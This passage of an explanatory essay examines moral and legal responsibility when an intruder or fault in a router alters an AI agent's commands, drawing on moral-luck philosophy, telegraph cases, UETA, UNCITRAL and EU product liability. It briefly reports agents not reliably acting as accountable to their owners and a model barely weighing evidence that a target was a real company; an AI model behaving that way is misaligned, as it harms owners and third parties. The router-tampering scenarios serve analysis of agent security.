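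Decisions depend on luck too, so the first premise is hard to save by judging the clerk only by her decision to send the command. Nagel cites Joel Feinberg's point that a coughing fit can interfere with a decision just as something can deflect a bullet. In a language model, an unlucky random draw can put a wrong digit into the command itself. Character and circumstances are also partly a matter of luck, so a strict requirement of control would leave almost nothing to judge. Nagel doesn't conclude that the requirement is false, because each time someone points out a new way in which control was missing, its absence does seem to matter.

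Other philosophers think moral luck is an illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes experiments by Kneer and Machery that partly support this view. Participants who compared two people whose actions differed only in outcome tended to blame them equally. Participants who read about only one of the two blamed that person more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they judged the person more negligent. Someone who investigates only the failed payment may therefore decide that the clerk was careless, without noticing that her colleagues skipped the same lookup all week.

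Zimmerman separates how much a person is to blame from how many things the person is responsible for. The two careless clerks are equally to blame, but one is also responsible for a $300 loss. This distinction works well for altered actions because the clerk controls how much care she takes, while the result depends on the channel.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore disagrees. People feel guiltier when they have caused harm, and he thinks the best explanation is that they really are more blameworthy. He also questions how much control the first premise should require. In the ordinary sense, a gunman who hits his target controls the shot, even though he doesn't control the wind. By this standard, the clerk controls her cancellations when they go through normally, and she can't disown a successful one just because the network might have failed.

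### What a blameless person still owes

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams called the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. It differs from a bystander's sorrow because it concerns the driver's own action, and he may want to make amends. Thomas Nagel agrees that the driver will feel terrible, but says the driver has no reason to reproach himself. Susan Wolf argues that a good person takes responsibility for such harm anyway, much as a generous person gives more than justice requires.

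Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required. On this view, a careful driver who kills a child owes the family an acknowledgement of his part, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, but he doesn't deserve blame or punishment. Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what a reason calls for, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A driver who shrugged off the death as bad luck would show disrespect for the child and the family.

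David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgment. Kiener presents his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes, but admits that his argument isn't conclusive.

If Kiener is right, the first premise holds at most for blame. A careful clerk still owes the stranger an explanation, because her command led to the cancellation and her job included avoiding mistaken cancellations. She would owe none if an intruder had invented the whole command, since she would not have caused the harm. Even if Shoemaker is right, the clerk should speak up, because she knows which reservation she meant.

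### Four altered commands

In the table, an intruder who has broken into a router alters the clerk's command. In the last three cases, the clerk wants to cancel a rival's reservation out of spite.

| Alteration | What the clerk answers for | What the intruder answers for | What the router's builder answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless command becomes harmful: a customer's own cancellation hits a stranger's booking | An explanation, and any reasonable check she skipped | The stranger's loss | Any careless weakness in the router, and its part in the loss |
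| A harmful command becomes harmless: the rival's booking number becomes one that doesn't exist | Trying to harm the rival | Tampering | Any careless weakness |
| One harm replaces another: a stranger loses a booking instead of the rival | Trying to harm the rival | The stranger's loss | Any careless weakness, and its part in the loss |
| Nothing changes: the intruder replaces the command with an identical one | Trying to harm the rival | The rival's loss | Any careless weakness, and its part in the loss |

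Responsibility depends on whether a fault or an override altered the command. If a fault makes a harmless command harmful, nobody is to blame for choosing the harm, and the main question is whether the builder or the clerk should have prevented it. A supervisor who overrides a command is responsible for the results, including any harm from replacing it with a worse one, even if they had every right to replace it.

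The clerk whose harmful command had no effect resembles Nagel's would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird. On Zimmerman's view, she is as much to blame as if she had succeeded, but responsible for less. The people who built a safety gate would deserve credit if it had stopped her, but the builder of a faulty system deserves none when the fault happens to prevent harm. The builder still has to fix the fault, because it could also spoil a harmless command.

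If the clerk meant to harm her rival but harmed a stranger instead, ignorance is a weak plea, even though *Book 5* counts hitting the wrong person as a mistake. Her responsibility for the stranger's loss depends on what changed her command. If the intruder picked the stranger, her command was only an opportunity, and a harmless one would have served equally well. If an ordinary fault redirected the command, she shares responsibility for the loss, because she knowingly sent something harmful through a channel that can misdirect commands.

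*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses a related case. A soldier uses a drone to find a terror suspect and orders it to fire, but a manufacturing defect has led the drone to the wrong person. The soldier is still responsible for the death, though less than if he had identified the target himself and used a pistol.

An alteration that doesn't change the outcome is the hardest case, because both the clerk and the intruder can say that the rival would have lost the booking anyway. If that excused them, nobody would be responsible for a harm that two people set out to cause. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which two assassins each fire a shot that would have killed on its own. Carolina Sartorio and Sara Bernstein think responsibility depends partly on how much each assassin contributed to the death, and different theories of causation give different answers. Matt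 Talbert replies that we can see how blameworthy the assassins are without a theory of causation.

Talbert's reply settles how much to blame the clerk, but not whether she is responsible for the cancellation. Her command never arrived, so she is like someone who decides to kill the king and finds that another assassin has already killed him. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* holds that such a person isn't responsible for the king's death. If the router had let her command through after reading it, she would be responsible for the cancellation.

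### The responsibility gap

If a language-model agent replaces the clerk, it is unclear whether anyone is responsible for what the table assigns to her. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual rule for machines, that the operator is responsible while a machine works as specified and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

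Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning while in use. Suppose a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower, and one day an executive misses an important meeting because it leaves her waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the lift had changed its own settings. The operator didn't choose it either. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible, and calls this the *responsibility gap*.

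The responsibility gap mainly concerns the agent's own decisions, so it is narrower for altered actions than it may seem. A harness that drops backslashes from commands is an ordinary defective product, like the exploding candle, even if the agent using it is unpredictable. The two problems can combine, though, if a model writes a command in an unexpected form and triggers an undiscovered flaw. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault even without learning machines. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the cost.

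Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, for different reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects the claim that responsibility requires control, using the example of the driver with epilepsy. People who deploy a self-driving car can't predict a particular crash, but they know that the car might hit a cyclist. The chapter concedes that a gap remains where nobody could have foreseen the harm, but argues that this would probably not be a disaster. Engineers can repair a system without punishing anyone, and people can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral.

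Kiener thinks too many people are responsible, rather than too few. Engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to a crash and had duties to prevent it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the responsibility gap only appears to exist because people treat an AI system as partly an agent. On this view the system can bear no responsibility, so designers answer for its architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking its work.

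Goetze takes the middle position that even if no human is to blame for what an autonomous system does, the professionals who designed it must still take responsibility, because their own agency is closely connected to it. This is compatible with much of what Matthias says, since Matthias asks whom it is fair to hold responsible for an outcome, while Goetze asks what designers should do about it.

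The views conflict directly over control, and the driver with epilepsy is a convincing counterexample to Matthias. A company may be unable to predict which reservations its agent will wrongly cancel, but it can predict that there will be some, and it can limit how many the agent may cancel without approval. That makes the company responsible for the limits it sets, but not blameworthy for every error within sensible limits.

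### Whether the AI agent can be responsible

Goetze argues that current autonomous systems can't be responsible, because they have no intentions and don't respond to moral reasons, and that blaming them is "merely shouting into the void". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* adds that blame makes sense only if it can affect its target, mentally or physically. The chapter says that machines don't have this capacity now, but doesn't rule it out for the future.

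Experiments can partly answer whether a system responds to reasons. When Anthropic reran its security incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 responded to a prohibition but barely to evidence that its target was a real company, which is the more obviously moral of the two reasons.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes, on practical grounds, that when an AI agent can do serious harm, outsiders and the state should have ways to hold accountable either the agent itself or someone connected with it, such as its owner. Holding the agent accountable could help when no owner can be found, but that doesn't show that the agent deserves blame. It could also backfire when the agent's action has been altered. If developers penalise a model in training for a harmful action that a router substituted, they may teach it to avoid the harmless command it wrote.

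For now, it is often unclear even which human should answer for an agent's action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested language-model agents and found that people tended to hold an agent's owner responsible, but the agents didn't reliably act as if they were accountable to that owner. The study leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user whose request triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. If the action was altered, the candidates also include the router's operator and anyone who broke into the router, and the stranger who lost a car may not know that either exists.

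## Legal liability for an altered action

Courts have to decide who pays for an altered action even when nobody can find the person who altered it. Judges first faced this problem in the nineteenth century, when telegraph clerks sometimes changed a word in a customer's message and left two innocent businesses with a loss.

### Telegrams that arrived wrong

In the English case of *Henkel v Pape* (1870), Pape told Henkel, a gun seller, that he might want as many as fifty rifles. He later wrote a telegram ordering three, but the clerk sent "the" instead of "three". Henkel took "the rifles" to mean all fifty and shipped them. Pape kept three and refused the rest. The court held that he owed for only three, because he had authorised the telegraph office to send only the message he wrote. Henkel therefore bore the loss, and English law generally gave the receiver of a telegram no claim against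 a telegraph company that the sender had hired.

Many American courts instead held the sender to the message as it arrived. Some reasoned that a sender makes the telegraph company his agent, so its mistakes bind him as an employee's would. Judge Emery of Maine gave a different reason in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* (1887). A lumber dealer had offered 800,000 wooden laths at "two ten", or $2.10 per thousand. The word "ten" was lost in transmission, and a buyer in Philadelphia accepted at $2.00. The court put the loss on the dealer because the person making an offer can choose how to send it, while the receiver can only act on what arrives. It also reasoned that business would slow down if nobody could rely on a telegram.

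Emery set two limits on this rule. A receiver who has reason to suspect an error may have to ask before acting, and a forged telegram doesn't bind the supposed sender, who never used the telegraph.

The dealer in turn recovered his $80 from the telegraph company. The company offered no explanation for the missing word, so the court presumed it was at fault. The company relied on a clause on its forms that limited its liability to the price of the telegram unless the sender paid half as much again to have the message sent back for comparison. The Maine court refused to enforce the clause, because telegraph companies held public franchises and owed the public care.

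In 1894, the US Supreme Court upheld a similar clause. A wool merchant had sent a message in code, and a change of one letter turned "bay", which meant "I have bought", into "buy". His agent bought a large quantity of wool, and the merchant lost more than $20,000 but could recover only what he had paid to send the message.

American courts never fully agreed on the sender's liability. Some treated the telegraph company as an independent business whose mistakes did not bind the sender, the same result as in *Henkel*. The English court asked what the sender had authorised, while the Maine court asked who had chosen the risky channel. These two tests can also lead to different results when an intermediary changes an AI agent's order.

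### Orders placed by software

Suppose a restaurant owner asks a purchasing agent to buy 10 chairs at $80 each. A software company, the deployer, runs the agent and connects it to a language model through a router. The model writes a call for 10 chairs, but an intruder in the router changes the number to 100. The deployer's software places the order, and the seller's software accepts it, charges the owner $8,000 and ships the chairs. The owner has paid $7,200 too much. If returning and reselling each unwanted chair costs $20, someone must bear the $1,800 loss.

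The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, has a section on such changes. Maine's version is the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. The section has three main rules:

1. The buyer and seller may have agreed on a security procedure for detecting changes. If one of them follows it and the other doesn't, and the procedure would have exposed the change, the one who followed it can cancel the effect of the altered message.
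2. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system can undo it if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what arrived as instructed, and not have benefited from it.
3. In all other cases, ordinary law applies, including the law of mistake and the parties' contract.

Suppose the owner and the seller have agreed that the owner's phone will send a separate note of the quantity with each order. If the note gives 10 and the seller's software never reads it, the first rule lets the owner escape the order for 100. But if the deployer's software signs the order just before sending it, the signature covers the altered quantity. The seller can check the signature properly and still ship 100 chairs, so the first rule doesn't help the owner.

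The second rule doesn't help either, because the owner made no mistake. If the owner had typed 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page, they could have undone the order. The Act therefore protects people better from their own typing errors than from alterations to their AI agent's calls.

Under the third rule, American law generally lets a buyer cancel a mistaken contract if the seller had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, unless the buyer had taken on the risk. Choosing a router may count as taking on the risk that it will alter an order. Courts disagreed on much the same question in the telegraph cases.

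The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another way to attribute it. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. The guide lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The restaurant benefited from the order, but the deployer controlled the settings, so each could argue that the other was the user.

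Article 8 gives the buyer a way out, though countries can leave it out when they enact the law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the seller can't rely on an action if two things are true:

- The buyer could not reasonably have expected it.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

The guide applies this article to errors in transmission and to interference by third parties, so it can cover a compromised router. The owner easily meets the first condition, but the second depends on what the seller could see. A restaurant's first order for 100 chairs looks ordinary, but the seller should question an order for 100 from a customer who has bought ten every spring. This is close to the rule in *Ayer*.

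The Model Law is less clear about an order that an intruder invents entirely. Under Emery, it would be a forgery that doesn't bind the owner. Article 7 attributes a system's output to a person rather than to the system, and UNCITRAL explains that the article isn't meant to verify who sent a message. Other law must determine when interference has gone so far that the order is no longer the owner's.

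The second condition is also hard to apply when nobody working for the seller saw the order. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the sales. The court asked what the trader's programmer had known when he wrote the program. Since he hadn't known that anyone would trade by mistake, the exchange lost. On this approach, a furniture seller whose programmer never considered altered orders would probably not "know" of one. But article 8 also covers what the seller should have known, and the case concerned programs that follow fixed rules, not language models.

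Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by settling liability in a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for this purpose. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not adopted.

### Product liability in the European Union

The rules on electronic contracts mainly divide losses between buyer and seller. Product liability lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, Directive 2024/2853) extends this to software, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. A company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own name, counts as a manufacturer.

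The Directive covers only certain kinds of harm to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless its owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

It doesn't cover money lost without any such harm, so the restaurant owner can't use it to recover the cost of the chairs. But if an intruder in a router alters a command from a home user's agent, and the altered command deletes the family photographs, the user can claim the cost of restoring them. If there is a free backup, there may be no financial loss to claim.

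The user would have to show that the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A security weakness can be a defect, for example if the software fails to meet safety-related cybersecurity rules. The intruder's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If a weakness in the router let the intruder in and restoring the photographs costs €2,000, the manufacturer owes the full amount, even if nobody ever finds the intruder. A court may reduce the amount if the user was also at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install a security update.

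Which manufacturer is liable depends on whether the agent's maker built the router in or agreed to its use. If it did, the user can claim from that maker for the router's defects, and often from the router's maker as well. Whichever company pays can then try to recover money from the other. Merely making it technically possible to connect another company's product doesn't count as agreeing to its use. Many popular agents let users choose their own router, so their makers could argue that a user who connected a bad router did so outside their control.

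In judging whether a product is safe, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people connect to it. The user could therefore argue that an agent that runs whatever a router returns is itself defective. No court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

Free, open-source software that people develop outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within its control. An agent maker whose own update brought a malicious release into its product, such as one of the malicious LiteLLM releases, might therefore have to pay for the resulting harm, even though someone else wrote the code.

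Proof is often the hardest part for the injured person, who rarely has records of what the router did. Under the Directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The court must also presume a defect if the product lacks logging required by law and the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Good records of calls can therefore protect a manufacturer as well as its customers.

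According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU's new product liability rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial software update can count as a new product and bring an older agent under the new rules.

The start date had not changed by early December 2026, but some countries were more prepared than others. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. People generally can't sue a private company directly under an EU directive, so they need a national law or a court willing to read existing law in line with the directive.

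For purely financial losses, Europeans still depend on contracts and national negligence law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

### What a signed mandate proves

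Liability for a financial loss often depends on what the buyer authorised, so payment companies have designed ways to record that authorisation. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 other organisations. The protocol is built around the *mandate*, a digital record of what an agent may buy. The user signs the mandate with a cryptographic key so that any later change can be detected.

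The first version of the protocol had three kinds of mandate. When the user is present, a *cart mandate* lists the exact items, price and seller. When the agent will shop alone, the user first signs an *intent mandate* that sets conditions such as a product type and a price limit. A *payment mandate* shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved.

What a mandate proves about the chairs depends on what the owner signed and when:

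| What the owner signed | Could the order for 100 chairs go through? | What the signature shows in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A cart with 10 chairs for $800 | Only if nobody compares the order with the cart | The owner approved 10 chairs |
| Permission to spend up to $1,000 on chairs | Only if nobody checks the limit | The owner allowed any order up to 12 chairs |
| Permission to spend up to $10,000 on chairs | Yes | The owner allowed an order of this size |
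| A cart with 100 chairs, after the router had changed the order | Yes | The owner approved 100 chairs, perhaps without reading the cart |

In the last two cases, the mandate helps the seller by showing that the order was within the owner's permission, even though neither the owner nor the model chose 100 chairs. A tighter limit therefore protects the owner better. With a $1,000 limit, the intruder could add at most two chairs, which would cost $160.

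A mandate also doesn't record where an order changed. To show that the model asked for 10 chairs and the router changed the number, the owner would need a copy of the model's original call. And if an agent turns the owner's request into a draft mandate, a router could alter the draft, and the owner would have to notice the change on the screen before signing.

When an agent logs in with its user's password, the bank has no record of what the user wanted, so mandates still provide better evidence. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes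 similar warnings from other large US banks.

US law limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but this protection generally doesn't cover transfers made by a person the consumer has given the means to access the account. Courts have not settled whether an AI agent counts as such a person, or whether this exception still applies when an intruder has altered the agent's instruction.

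### Five sides of one dispute

No court appears to have decided a case in which a router altered an AI agent's order, so the five parties to the dispute over the chairs would have to argue from older cases and general rules.

**The owner** would rely on *Henkel* to argue that she authorised an order for 10 chairs, so there was no contract for 100. She could point to a signed cart, a low spending limit, or a history of small orders that should have made the seller suspicious. Her case is much stronger if she reports the problem as soon as the chairs arrive and doesn't use the extra ones. She could also claim from the deployer, which chose the router and could have compared the order with her request before sending it.

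**The seller** would rely on *Ayer*. It received a normal order and could not have known that the order passed through a router, or chosen a different one. This argument is weaker if the seller accepts orders only through its own software and the change happened there, because the seller then chose that part of the channel. It is weaker still if the seller received a mandate for 10 chairs and didn't check it.

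**The deployer** would argue that the agent was acting for the restaurant, so the contract is between the owner and the seller. It would also point to any limit on liability in its terms of service. But its position is difficult because it has a contract with the owner and chose the router when it could have connected directly to the model provider. If a court treats the deployer as the owner's agent in the legal sense, like a human buyer working on commission, the owner might be bound by the order and then recover her loss from the deployer. It is unsettled how far agency law applies to a company whose software makes the purchases.

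**The model provider** has the simplest defence: its model's output specified 10 chairs. Its own logs are some evidence of this, though a signed response would be better evidence and would also have let the deployer detect the change. The owner might argue that the provider was careless not to sign its responses. The provider could answer that no major provider did, as Liu and colleagues found, but following industry practice may not be enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The owner also has no contract with the provider, and many US states restrict claims of carelessness for purely financial loss.

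**The router operator** would blame the intruder and rely on its terms, which might limit its liability to the fee it charged, perhaps two cents for routing the call. In *Ayer*, the Maine court refused to enforce such a clause, but its reasons depended on the public role of telegraph companies. The Supreme Court's later decision favours the operator. The deployer could argue that an operator with no record of what happened should be presumed at fault, as the telegraph company was in *Ayer*. Whether either part of *Ayer* extends to routers is undecided.

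The arguments change if nobody tampered with the order. If a software fault turned 10 into 100, the operator has no intruder to blame, and the case looks even more like *Ayer*. If the owner had authorised the deployer to increase orders for a bulk discount, the change was an override, and the seller could hold her to the order. Her only complaint would be that the deployer used its authority badly.

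The seller will probably win against the owner if the order looked normal and the owner has no mandate that contradicts it. The loss would then most likely pass to the deployer, which has contracts with both the owner and the router operator, and stay there if the operator's terms are enforceable. But few businesses would go to court over $1,800. They are more likely to settle with a card refund or a discount on the next order, so courts may not answer these questions until a much larger loss occurs.
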